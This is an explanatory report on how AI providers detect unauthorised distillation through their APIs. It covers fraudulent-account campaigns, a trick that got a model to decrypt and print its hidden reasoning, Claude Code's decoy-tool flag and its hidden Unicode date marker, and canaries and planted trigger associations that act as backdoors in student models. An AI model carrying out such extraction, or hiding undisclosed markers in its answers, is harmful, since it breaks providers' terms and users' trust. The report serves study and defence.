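# Canaries, fingerprints and watermarks for detecting model distillation through commercial APIs

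## What a provider needs to detect

Distillation, in machine learning, is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it on their own models to make small, cheap versions that keep much of the ability of the large ones. In 2026 it also became the subject of a dispute between US companies, which sell access to their language models over the internet, and several Chinese companies, which the US companies accuse of training competing models on the answers. Below, "distillation" on its own means training without permission from the company that runs the teacher.

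That company, the provider, sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a request and receive the model's answer. The distiller is whoever collects those answers to train another model. To catch distillers, a provider can plant markers, which are anything it deliberately places in a request, an answer, or the definition of a tool the model may call, so as to recognise it later. How much the provider can learn from a marker depends on what passes from teacher to student and how much of that transfer the provider can observe.

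### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller first needs access to the model. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, does not sell to customers in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that evade this restriction with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

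Distillers also target one ability at a time, sending the same prompt template in tens of thousands of variants. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt with instructions to act as an expert data analyst and back findings with "complete and transparent reasoning", which would look normal coming from an ordinary customer.

The distiller's software stores each prompt with its answer and, where it can get it, the teacher's reasoning. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes datasets built from such triplets. The distiller then filters the data, and has good reason to remove refusals, wrong answers, near-duplicates and any passage in which the teacher gives its own name. It may also look for sabotage. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued on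 8 September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that distillers run quality checks designed to detect a provider's countermeasures.

What survives the filter goes into fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already exists. Take a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁ to *y*ₜ. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

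$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The student learns to give high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula gives equal weight to tokens that carry the teacher's skill and tokens that carry its habits, so a rare phrase or a slight preference for certain words counts the same as a correct step in a proof. Every marker in the wording of an answer relies on this equal weighting.

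Some distillers use less of the teacher's wording. Anthropic says the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could be used to train a student by reinforcement learning (training by reward). A marker in the text around a grade may never reach the student, because the student can be trained on the grade alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes an intermediate method, in which the distiller trains a separate model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer do so. The student never copies the teacher's text directly, but it could still pick up a pattern conspicuous enough for the discriminator to detect.

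A distiller working through an API sees the text of the teacher's answers but not its internals. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, which are more useful for training a student than the chosen token alone. A company that distils its own model can also use the full probability distribution or the model's internal activations. Providers most closely guard the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. Customers usually get a summary of it or nothing.

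Exact reasoning traces are more useful to a distiller than summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security work, in which student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to make up for missing traces by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces a plausible reconstruction that may differ from the actual trace.

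The provider can see requests, accounts, payment details, network addresses and its own answers. It can't see how the distiller filters those answers, what other data the distiller adds, or the training run. It also can't test a student model that the distiller keeps in-house. If the distiller publishes the student's weights (its trained parameters), the provider can run an open-weight test, which reads the probabilities the suspect model gives to each token. If the distiller only sells access, the provider is limited to a black-box test, which uses the text the suspect model returns.

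### The campaigns alleged in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

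In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September Anthropic's figure for Alibaba was 151 million exchanges (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*).

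The US government has also made this accusation. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

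Parts of the advisory should be read with caution. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive licence. Training on that model's outputs looks much like what the Frontier Model Forum calls authorised distillation.

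The campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, was smaller and directly targeted the reasoning traces. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, and by 28 July, when it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another, and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether the rest belonged to the same campaign.

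These counts are hard to compare because the accusers report different units, including accounts, users, prompts, exchanges and tokens, and none of them knows how much of the material a distiller kept after filtering. The June figures for Alibaba average roughly 1,160 exchanges per account over a period of weeks, which a busy programmer could match. OpenAI's peak averages four prompts per user over two days. A few accounts may have been much heavier than average, but at these rates a limit on each account's usage would catch little, because the campaigns show up as a pattern across accounts.

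Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the three agencies also recognise it as legitimate and useful. Their complaint is that the distillers acted without permission, breaking the terms of service and, in Anthropic's case, the regional restrictions too. Chinese commentators also consider distillation legitimate, and dispute the accusations on that basis. A paper from Fudan University (2026) describes it as a "widely accepted industry technique" that US laboratories have recast as theft. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the allegations are meant to hold back China's technology.

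The accused companies have said little publicly. Alibaba had not replied to the *Global Times*, the Chinese newspaper Chen and Zhang write for, when their article appeared. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but published without one. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. It does report public scepticism, with commentators pointing out that Anthropic had itself faced accusations over how it collected data, including a case over scraping content from Reddit.

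### Collectors, texts and models

An accusation of distillation combines three questions: who is collecting the outputs, whether a given text came from the teacher, and whether a given model was trained on such text. Each requires a different kind of evidence, and a firm answer to one may not settle the others.

A request marker is information in a client's request that helps identify the collector by showing where the request came from. Anthropic based its February attributions on other evidence about traffic, such as network addresses and account metadata. Such evidence can identify a collector without establishing what the collector did with the responses. A request for help with a bug may look the same to the provider as one meant to gather training data. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for both internal software work and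 distillation.

The main tool for identifying the origin of a text is the watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. If a provider obtained a suspicious dataset, a watermark could show that the provider's own model had written the contents, but not who had collected them or how. Customers legitimately publish model answers on websites and in code repositories, and anyone who gathers text from the web will pick some up.

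Most accusations depend on the remaining question, about the model, and to answer it the provider has to examine the student's behaviour. A canary is a rare string, fact or habit that the provider plants so that its reappearance in a student points back to the source. A decoy tool is the definition of a tool that does not exist, placed among the real tools offered to an agent (a model that acts by calling programs). It can serve the same purpose if the suspect later tries to call it. Watermarks can help again here, because a model trained on watermarked text may retain a faint trace of the pattern. Researchers call that trace radioactivity.

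A provider cannot tell from any of these how a student obtained its text. Some of the laboratories in Anthropic's September report bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A student trained on these transcripts could carry every canary in them even if its maker had never opened an account, and a request marker would point to the customer who had the original conversation.

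The word "fingerprinting" is also confusing because it has three meanings. Anthropic uses "behavioral fingerprinting" for systems that recognise suspicious patterns in API traffic, which are evidence about the collector. Researchers use the word for marks that a developer plants in a model or its outputs, and also for traits that pass from teacher to student without anyone planting them. In the rest of this report, "fingerprint" appears only in the phrase "natural fingerprint", which means these unplanted traits. Planted marks go by their specific names, and the study of traffic is called "traffic analysis".

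### False accusations and missed students

Any test for a marker can flag a model that did not train on the marked text or miss one that did. The false-positive rate is how often it makes the first error, and the true-positive rate is how often it avoids the second.

Suppose a provider picks twenty questions that each have two equally good answers, and tosses a coin for each to decide which answer its model will always give. A model that did not train on the chosen answers should match about ten of them. A suspect model matches sixteen. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the suspect did not train on the chosen answers. Here it is the chance of sixteen or more heads in twenty tosses, about 0.006.

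Using a coin rules out shared training data as an explanation for the agreement. If the provider had used its model's existing preferences instead, an unrelated model might have agreed on sixteen questions because both had learned from the same web pages, and the figure of 0.006 would have meant nothing.

The provider needs a threshold to decide which counts justify an accusation. If it accuses every model that agrees fifteen times or more, the false-positive rate is about 2.1%. The true-positive rate depends on how well students learn the planted answers. If a student has an 80% chance of giving the planted answer to each question, the test catches about 80% of students. Raising the threshold to seventeen cuts the false-positive rate to about 0.13%, but the test then catches only 41% of students.

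The probability that a suspect model is innocent depends partly on how many of the tested models trained on the provider's answers, so a p-value of 0.006 does not mean a 0.6% chance of innocence. If a provider tests a hundred models, five of which trained on its answers, a threshold of fifteen should produce about four correct accusations and two false ones, so a third of the accused models would be innocent. Raising the threshold to seventeen would nearly eliminate false accusations but miss three of those five models.

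## Markers in requests and tool definitions

A programming assistant such as Claude Code sends the provider much more than the user's question. The client, the program on the user's computer, adds a system prompt (standing instructions, along with facts such as today's date), the conversation so far, and definitions of the tools the model may call. Each definition gives a tool's name, purpose and required inputs. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in its answer. The client then runs the tool and sends back the result.

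A provider that also writes the client can put a marker in any of these parts. All the deployed examples that outsiders have described in detail come from Claude Code. Outsiders found two after Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, and users found the third by reverse-engineering the program.

### Decoy tools

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a debugging file that let anyone recover the readable source code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counts more than 512,000 lines across 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error and withdrew the release, but developers had already copied it widely, and they began publishing their findings on 31 March. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the second such leak in just over a year.

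One of those developers, alex000kim, pointed out a setting named ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When it is on, the client can add the field `anti_distillation: ['fake_tools']` to its requests. In alex000kim's reading, this field instructs Anthropic's server to add definitions of non-existent tools to the system prompt, so that anyone who records the traffic to train a model collects polluted data.

The client sends the field only if Anthropic compiled the program with the setting on, the user is running the command-line version, the client is set to get the model from Anthropic's own service, and a switch that Anthropic controls remotely is on. The code excerpt in LocoreMind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026) shows that this switch is off by default.

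Analysts disagree about whether ordinary users' clients ever sent the field. LocoreMind concludes that the public version never did, because a file in the published code makes every setting of this kind return "false". That file is a stand-in for part of Anthropic's build system, so it can't show how Anthropic compiled the program it shipped. alex000kim treats the mechanism as able to run in a customer's session. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the remote switch was set.

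The server's part is even less certain, because the client only sends the field. *Sandbox & Safety*, a guide to the source code, says the server "presumably" adds the decoy definitions, but notes that nobody can observe this from the client. The leaked code includes no decoy tools, so outsiders don't know whether Anthropic ever wrote any or, if it did, how many there were and what they were called.

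It is also unclear how the decoys would have reached a distiller. Someone recording traffic on the user's side captures the request before the server adds anything to it, so the decoys would show up in the recording only if Claude mentioned them or tried to call them. LocoreMind assumes that Claude would sometimes do so. But a decoy has no program behind it, so every call would fail, and paying customers would see the errors. To pollute a dataset without annoying customers, Anthropic would have needed Claude to call decoys rarely, or only in sessions it already suspected of distillation. The client's code doesn't show whether Anthropic did either.

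Polluting a distiller's data is a different aim from detecting a student. According to LocoreMind, a student that learns to call nonexistent tools produces broken output, and its maker has trouble working out why. The same habit could in principle serve as a canary. If the recorded answers contained calls to a decoy tool, training on them would make the student more likely to write that tool's name in similar situations. The provider could then give a suspect model a programming task with an ordinary set of tools and see whether it tries to call the decoy.

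Such a test would need a carefully chosen name, because models sometimes invent tools on their own, and many of them might invent one called `search_files`. If the provider instead draws the decoy's name at random from 1,000 equally plausible ones, a model that never trained on the provider's answers but invents one tool from that list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the drawn name. If it invents twenty different ones during the test, the chance is 2%. As with the coin tosses described earlier, these probabilities can be calculated because the draw is random.

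The name would also have to appear in the training data often enough for the student to learn it. LocoreMind says the server generates its decoys dynamically, although this can't be confirmed from the client's code. If the names changed with every request, they would be harder for a distiller to filter out, but each would appear too rarely for the student to learn it. A name that stayed the same within one account would be easier to learn and could later link a student to that account.

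None of these analyses reports a student calling one of Anthropic's decoys. Anthropic did not list decoy tools among the evidence for its February accusations. Providers can also mark an agent's genuine actions, which avoids the problem of failed calls.

### The mark in the date

Claude Code sends the model the current date in the sentence "Today's date is 2026-06-30." For about three months in 2026, the punctuation of that sentence could also encode where the client was sending its requests.

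The Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed this first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). The web developer Thereallo published the relevant code from version 2.1.196, which was current on 30 June, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026), by another developer, Schmalbach, compares several versions of the program and reproduces the behaviour.

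By default the client sends requests straight to Anthropic's own address, and in that case it left the date alone. Users can also set a different address. Some companies do this to pass all requests through an internal gateway, and customers of unauthorised resellers do it to reach the reseller's server. When the client found a different address, it ran three yes-or-no checks:

- whether the address belonged to any of 147 listed domains;
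- whether the address contained any of 11 keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI companies and their services;
- whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.

The two checks on the address have four possible outcomes, and the client wrote a different character in "Today's" for each.

| Address on the domain list | Address contains a keyword | Character in "Today's" |
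|---|---|---|
| No | No | Plain apostrophe (U+0027) |
| Yes | No | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| No | Yes | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Yes | Yes | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

The codes in the table are the characters' numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The four characters look almost the same on most screens, but software can easily tell them apart. The date separator was a slash for the Shanghai and Urumqi time zones and a hyphen for all others. Four characters and two separators make eight combinations, which is three bits of information.

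Schmalbach ran the function with several example settings. With the address proxyai.com and a Berlin time zone, it produced the quotation mark and hyphens, because that domain is on the domain list. With api.deepseek.com and the same time zone, it produced the modifier apostrophe and hyphens, because the address contains a keyword but isn't on the list. With deepseek.cn and a Shanghai time zone, all three answers were yes, so it produced the prime and the date 2026/06/30.

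A plain apostrophe with hyphens is ambiguous because the client wrote it both for everyone who used Anthropic's own address, including people in Shanghai, and for anyone outside China whose gateway matched neither list.

The first entry in the domain list is "cn". Thereallo's excerpt shows that the code compares the ends of addresses, so every address under China's national domain counted as a match, whether it belonged to an AI laboratory or a university. Other entries cover large companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, and addresses that look like those of Claude resellers, such as claude-opus.top. The keywords include deepseek, moonshot and zhipu, as well as xaminim, which is "minimax" spelled backwards. Anthropic stored both lists in a lightly scrambled form, which hid them from a simple text search.

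Putting the marker inside the prompt made sense if the targets were resellers. The *WIRED* article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations" that buy access to Claude outside China and pass it on to users inside the country. Anthropic sees the transfer station's account and network address, from which it can learn little about the person using it. But the prompt comes from that person's own client, and the transfer station has to forward it for Claude to do the work. Schmalbach recorded no live traffic, so it isn't known how often resellers forwarded the marked sentence to Anthropic.

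Schmalbach found a plain date in version 2.1.90 and the marker in version 2.1.91. The Decoder reports that 2.1.91 was released on 2 April 2026 and that its release notes didn't mention the change. The source code that leaked on 31 March was three versions older, so people who read it could not have found the marker.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March", which is slightly before the release of the first version known to contain it. Shihipar said the aim was to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Shihipar added that the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations", had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates that version to 1 July and doesn't mention the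 marker in its list of changes. A Chinese government warning, reported by Hiru News, names 2.1.196 as the last affected version.

It isn't known how Anthropic used the information. The Chinese security company Antiy examined the client and confirmed that it could write the marks, but Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* classes as inference any claim that the marks were used to block users or change how the model responds to them. The marker was introduced too late to help with the accusations of February 2026. It was active during the April to June campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, whose domain alibaba-inc.com is on the list, but Shihipar's explanation cites no case in which it helped.

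### The check for the genuine client

The source code leaked in March also contained a way for Anthropic's server to tell the real Claude Code from an imitation. According to alex000kim, the program put five zeros in a field of each request, and a lower layer of the software replaced them just before sending with a computed value that the server could check. The leaked code doesn't show whether the server refused requests that failed the check or only recorded them.

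alex000kim connects this check with a dispute over prices. Ten days before the leak, Anthropic had made legal threats against OpenCode, another programming tool, which let users reach Claude at subscription rates when Anthropic wanted them to pay by the token. The check could also expose a distiller whose own software posed as Claude Code. It would do nothing against a distiller who collected answers with the genuine program, as the US agencies say MiniMax did.

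### Why a request marker can't identify a student

The date marker could give Anthropic only broad information about the channel through which a request arrived. It recorded that an address was on the domain list, but not which address it was. An engineer at Baidu and a hobbyist using a cheap reseller would have produced the same quotation mark. Two customers of one reseller would also have looked the same unless their time zones differed. Resellers mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so a marked request was much more likely to come from a suspicious channel than from a proven distiller.

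A keyword match could have been stronger evidence. A request addressed to api.deepseek.com goes to DeepSeek's server, so Anthropic would receive it only if that server forwarded it. A steady stream of such requests at Anthropic would suggest that a server with the laboratory's name in its address was forwarding traffic to Claude. But the server might belong to a reseller that offers several companies' models, or to engineers who wanted help with their code.

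The marker also would not pass into a student. In the training described earlier, the student learns to predict the tokens of the teacher's answer. The date sentence is part of the prompt, and Claude is unlikely to copy its punctuation into a reply about a programming bug. A distiller could train on millions of answers to marked requests and produce a student that writes no unusual apostrophes, so the provider would have no trace of the marker to test for, even with the student's weights.

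A decoy tool is also placed in the request, but a call to it would be part of the answer, and the student trains on answers. This is the only reason a decoy could reveal a student when the date marker could not.

The date marker and the request for decoy tools both rely on software on the distiller's own computer, so a distiller who knows about them can stop them from reaching the provider. Once distillers do this, the provider would mostly be marking people who hadn't heard about the markers or had no reason to avoid them.

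### The dispute over undisclosed markers

Thereallo argues that determined distillers would evade the date marker, but that it would still catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things", such as routing requests through a company gateway or a research setup.

Thereallo's main objection, however, is that Anthropic put users' trust at risk by hiding a classification of them inside an ordinary sentence, when it could have sent the same information in a documented field. Claude Code can read a user's files, run commands and change code, and users accept this because they believe they know what the program does. Once they find one hidden signal, they have less reason to believe the company's other statements about privacy. Thereallo doesn't call the marker malicious, and agrees that Anthropic has good reason to look for resellers and distillers. LegitMichel777 went further and called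 the marker "a fundamental violation of user trust".

Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, notes that the timing was awkward for Anthropic, which had refused to let the US government use Claude to surveil people in the United States. The reaction in China was stronger. Baptista and Pan (2026), in *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks*, reported for Reuters that Alibaba had decided to ban Claude Code from its workplaces from 10 July. On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" that could transmit users' location and "identity-related identifiers" without their consent.

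The published code supports only part of that warning. The marker revealed whether the computer used a mainland Chinese time zone, a rough indication of location, but contained no name or account number. Thereallo's excerpt shows that Claude Code can also put the user's email address in the same block of context, as a plain sentence. The address would identify a person far better than three bits of punctuation, but it wasn't hidden as the marker was.

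Antiy's assessment is useful because the company is not sympathetic to Anthropic and says it writes from the perspective of China's national security interests. It found too little evidence to call the marker spyware and preferred the term "backdoor risk". It also notes that Anthropic's privacy policy already lists the time zone among automatically collected data. The assessment wrongly dates the Reddit post to March.

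Antiy proposes four standards for such a system: users should know which signals it collects, its method should be proportionate to its aim, it should collect no more than necessary, and users should be able to appeal against the consequences. The date marker does well on limiting collection, since it sent three bits where an ordinary usage log might have included the gateway's full address. It fails on disclosure, and users who didn't know about it could hardly appeal. Antiy adds that many logging systems convert similar characters into one standard form, so a company's own security staff might have searched its logs and missed the marks.

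*China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that this was an experiment against abuse and not a backdoor. The company had a real problem with abuse. Belanger cites a *Washington Post* finding that resellers offered subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. There is also a clear case for secrecy, because a distiller who reads about such a marker in the release notes can avoid it the same day. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had published no detailed account of the episode as of 7 July.

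However, a company can disclose that it uses markers without revealing how they work. Schmalbach suggests that Anthropic could have told users that prompts may include information about routing, without saying where or in what form. This would have warned distillers that some marker existed, but large distillers presumably assume that already. Anthropic gained about three months by keeping quiet, but disclosure would have spared it most of the charge of deception.

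Decoy tools would need a different kind of disclosure from the date marker, which changed a character or two and probably didn't affect the quality of Claude's work. False tool definitions could take up space in the prompt and might lead the model to attempt calls that fail, so customers would have practical as well as privacy reasons to know about them.

alex000kim notes that OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which do similar work to Claude Code, are open source, but argues that the two companies released a toolkit rather than the complete workings of their main products. Anyone can therefore search these clients for a marker like the one in the date, but not for false definitions that a server adds later. Anthropic's markers became public through an accident and the curiosity of a few users, so the lack of equally detailed accounts for OpenAI and Google is weak evidence about whether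 those companies use markers.

Anthropic has since introduced a measure against distillation that doesn't depend on secrecy. *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers had been editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its hidden reasoning. For Anthropic's newest models, the server now checks whether the earlier parts have changed and returns an error if they have, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. Anthropic published the rule with guides for developers whose software it would affect. Publishing the rule doesn't weaken the check, because the check runs on Anthropic's own server.

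## Canaries and planted habits in answers and actions

The simplest marker to plant in answers is a canary, which must be something a model would not produce by chance. The provider puts it in a small share of its answers and later gives a suspect model prompts that should elicit it.

### A rare string

Suppose the provider draws 12 characters at random from the 26 letters and ten digits. There are 36¹² possible strings, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. A model that had never seen the chosen string could write a billion random ones and have about a 1 in 5 billion chance of producing it. If a suspect model writes the string, the provider can rule out coincidence.

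A student model is less certain to learn the string. If the provider puts it in one answer in 10,000, a collection the size of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 340 copies. The distiller may remove many of them before training. A program that removes duplicate answers would keep them, because the rest of each answer is different, but one that removes duplicate sentences might delete all but one. A search for odd phrases that recur in unrelated answers could find every copy.

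If all 340 copies survived, they might be enough. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) taught models a planted habit with only 50 to 100 marked examples. They cite earlier evidence that success depends on the number of marked examples rather than their share of the data. But their models only had to learn when to do something they could already do, which they argue is easier than memorising a rare combination of tokens. Meng, Gong and colleagues also marked one example in 20 for their main results, and never fewer than one in 100. A student that sees the string once in 10,000 answers is trained on far more unrelated text between copies.

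The provider also needs a prompt that will make the suspect model produce the string. If the string is scattered through unrelated answers, no particular question will bring it out. One solution is to put the same few words, such as "internal reference code", before every copy of the string, and then ask the suspect model to continue from those words.

With the student's weights, the provider could detect a planted string that the student has only partly learned. It would measure the probability the student gives to the string after the words that precede it, then do the same for 999 strings drawn in the same way but never planted. If the student had not trained on the planted string, that string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability.

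Honest customers would receive the canary too. A provider that sends 100 million answers a day would put the string in 10,000 of them. The string would look like a glitch in a conversation, but in generated code it could end up in a configuration file or a database. An invented fact would look more natural and be harder to filter out, but the provider would be giving paying customers false information.

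The provider could limit the harm by sending canaries only to accounts it already suspects. Marking one answer in 100 would then be acceptable, and would put 34,000 copies in the same collection. Other customers of the same resellers would still receive canaries, and this approach would miss any campaign the provider didn't already suspect.

### Canaries on web pages

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, put canaries in web pages rather than API outputs to find out which scrapers (programs that collect web pages) supply which commercial chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a hometown. The sites filled the blanks differently for each visitor, which they recognised by its network and the name its software gave. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about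 these people and companies. If a chatbot's answer included a hometown that only one visitor had received, the information had probably come through that visitor.

The researchers got planted details from 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, returned none. Claude returned details served to the Brave search engine's scraper, and the connection between Claude and Brave was already public. Moonshot's Kimi returned details served to a long list of visitors that presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

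These results provide little evidence about whether a student would learn a canary. The chatbots searched the web, or stored copies of it, while answering, so a detail could appear in an answer without the model having been trained on it. Seiden and colleagues say their short study probably captured this kind of retrieval. A distiller's student would have to learn the canary during training and reproduce it later without looking it up.

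The study is more useful for how it handled coincidental matches. Its canaries were mostly ordinary names and words, and the shortest list of possible values had 4,761 entries. A chatbot that invents a value from that list has a 1 in 4,761 chance of matching one particular visitor. But an average site had 592 visitors, so the chance of matching at least one of them is about 12%. Seiden and colleagues therefore had good reason to ignore single matches. The chance that two invented values both match the same visitor is about 1 in 38,000.

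A provider would face the same problem if it gave every account its own canary to find out which account had supplied the data. With 24,000 accounts and a list of 4,761 names, many accounts would share a name. The provider would need long random strings or several canaries per account.

Natural-looking canaries also caused mistakes that random strings would avoid. The sites sometimes gave two visitors the same first name. A chatbot that mentioned a knowledge cutoff of 2024 appeared to match a visitor whose planted number was 2024. The researchers discarded all matches on numbers and all matches in which one planted value was part of another.

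### A planted association

A provider can also teach the student a fixed response to a secret trigger, so it knows in advance what to ask a suspect model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) do this by having a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces before the customer sees them. They instruct it to keep the logical steps and the final answer, and to add a statement of the form "trigger = target" somewhere inconspicuous. In the main experiment, the statement was "x137 = 666". To test a suspect, the provider sends it "x137 =" and checks whether it answers 666.

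The paper sets four conditions for such a marker. Let *T* be the teacher and *T*ᴿ the same teacher with its traces rewritten. *S*ᴿ is a student trained on the rewritten traces, and *S*₀ is a student trained on the original traces. *V* is a test that returns 1 if it finds the marker μ, Acc is accuracy on a set of problems, and ε is a small number.

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[V(S^R,\mu)=1] &\ge 1-\varepsilon \\
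\Pr[V(S_0,\mu)=1] &\le \varepsilon \\
\mathrm{Acc}(S_0)-\mathrm{Acc}(S^R) &\le \varepsilon \\
\mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T^R) &\le \varepsilon
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition requires a true-positive rate close to 1, and the second a false-positive rate close to 0. The third requires that the marker not make the student noticeably worse. A noticeable drop in quality would also give the distiller a reason to look for the marker. The fourth protects the provider's customers. The second condition is strict because *S*₀ is also a student of the same teacher, so a test that only recognised the teacher's general style would fail it.

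The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b rewrote the traces. Ma and colleagues marked 10% of the traces for problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, which is roughly 500 traces, judging by the size of the dataset. Each student went through the data four times. They ran 100 trials of the test on each student, with five or twenty queries per trial. For comparison, they trained other students on data in which an existing method had inserted the same statement without rewriting the whole trace.

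| Student | Rewritten, 5 queries | Rewritten, 20 queries | Inserted, 5 queries | Inserted, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 27% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

The table gives true-positive rates. The false-positive rate was zero except for Llama-3.1-8B with twenty queries, where it was 2%. The paper also tested an older method that marks text by replacing words with chosen synonyms. With five queries, it flagged 94% of trials on the marked Llama-3.1-8B student but also 76% on the unmarked one, so a positive result would have been very weak evidence that a student was trained on marked text.

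A 2% error rate over twenty queries means the unmarked student answered 666 about once per thousand queries. This is unsurprising, since a model asked to complete "x137 =" will usually output a number, and 666 is a famous one. A longer, randomly drawn number would make false matches much rarer, and the provider could calculate their probability.

Ma and colleagues also tried associations with an obvious meaning. In one, the trigger was a question about who the model's teacher was, and the target was "Canada Goose". In another, the trigger was a question about whether the model had been distilled from watermarked outputs, and the target was "Yes". Five queries were enough to identify the students in nearly all cases, except for Llama-3.2-3B with the second association. But a "Yes" is poor evidence because an unrelated model might give the same answer.

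With the marker, the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.76% to 90.98%. In related experiments, the authors attribute such gains to the larger rewriting model, which corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider whose best model is the teacher has no stronger model to correct its answers, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for a second model to process each answer it marks.

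Accuracy doesn't measure all the harm to customers either, because a reader who finds "x137 = 666" in a solution about train timetables may doubt the rest of it. The method also assumes that customers can see the reasoning trace. A provider that hides the trace would have to put the association in the summary or the answer, where customers are more likely to notice it.

### A habit of asking questions

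A planted habit can look ordinary. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make a teacher end its answers with a question about the user's goal or circumstances. A student trained on these answers should pick up the habit, and the provider can measure it by sending the student ordinary prompts and counting these questions.

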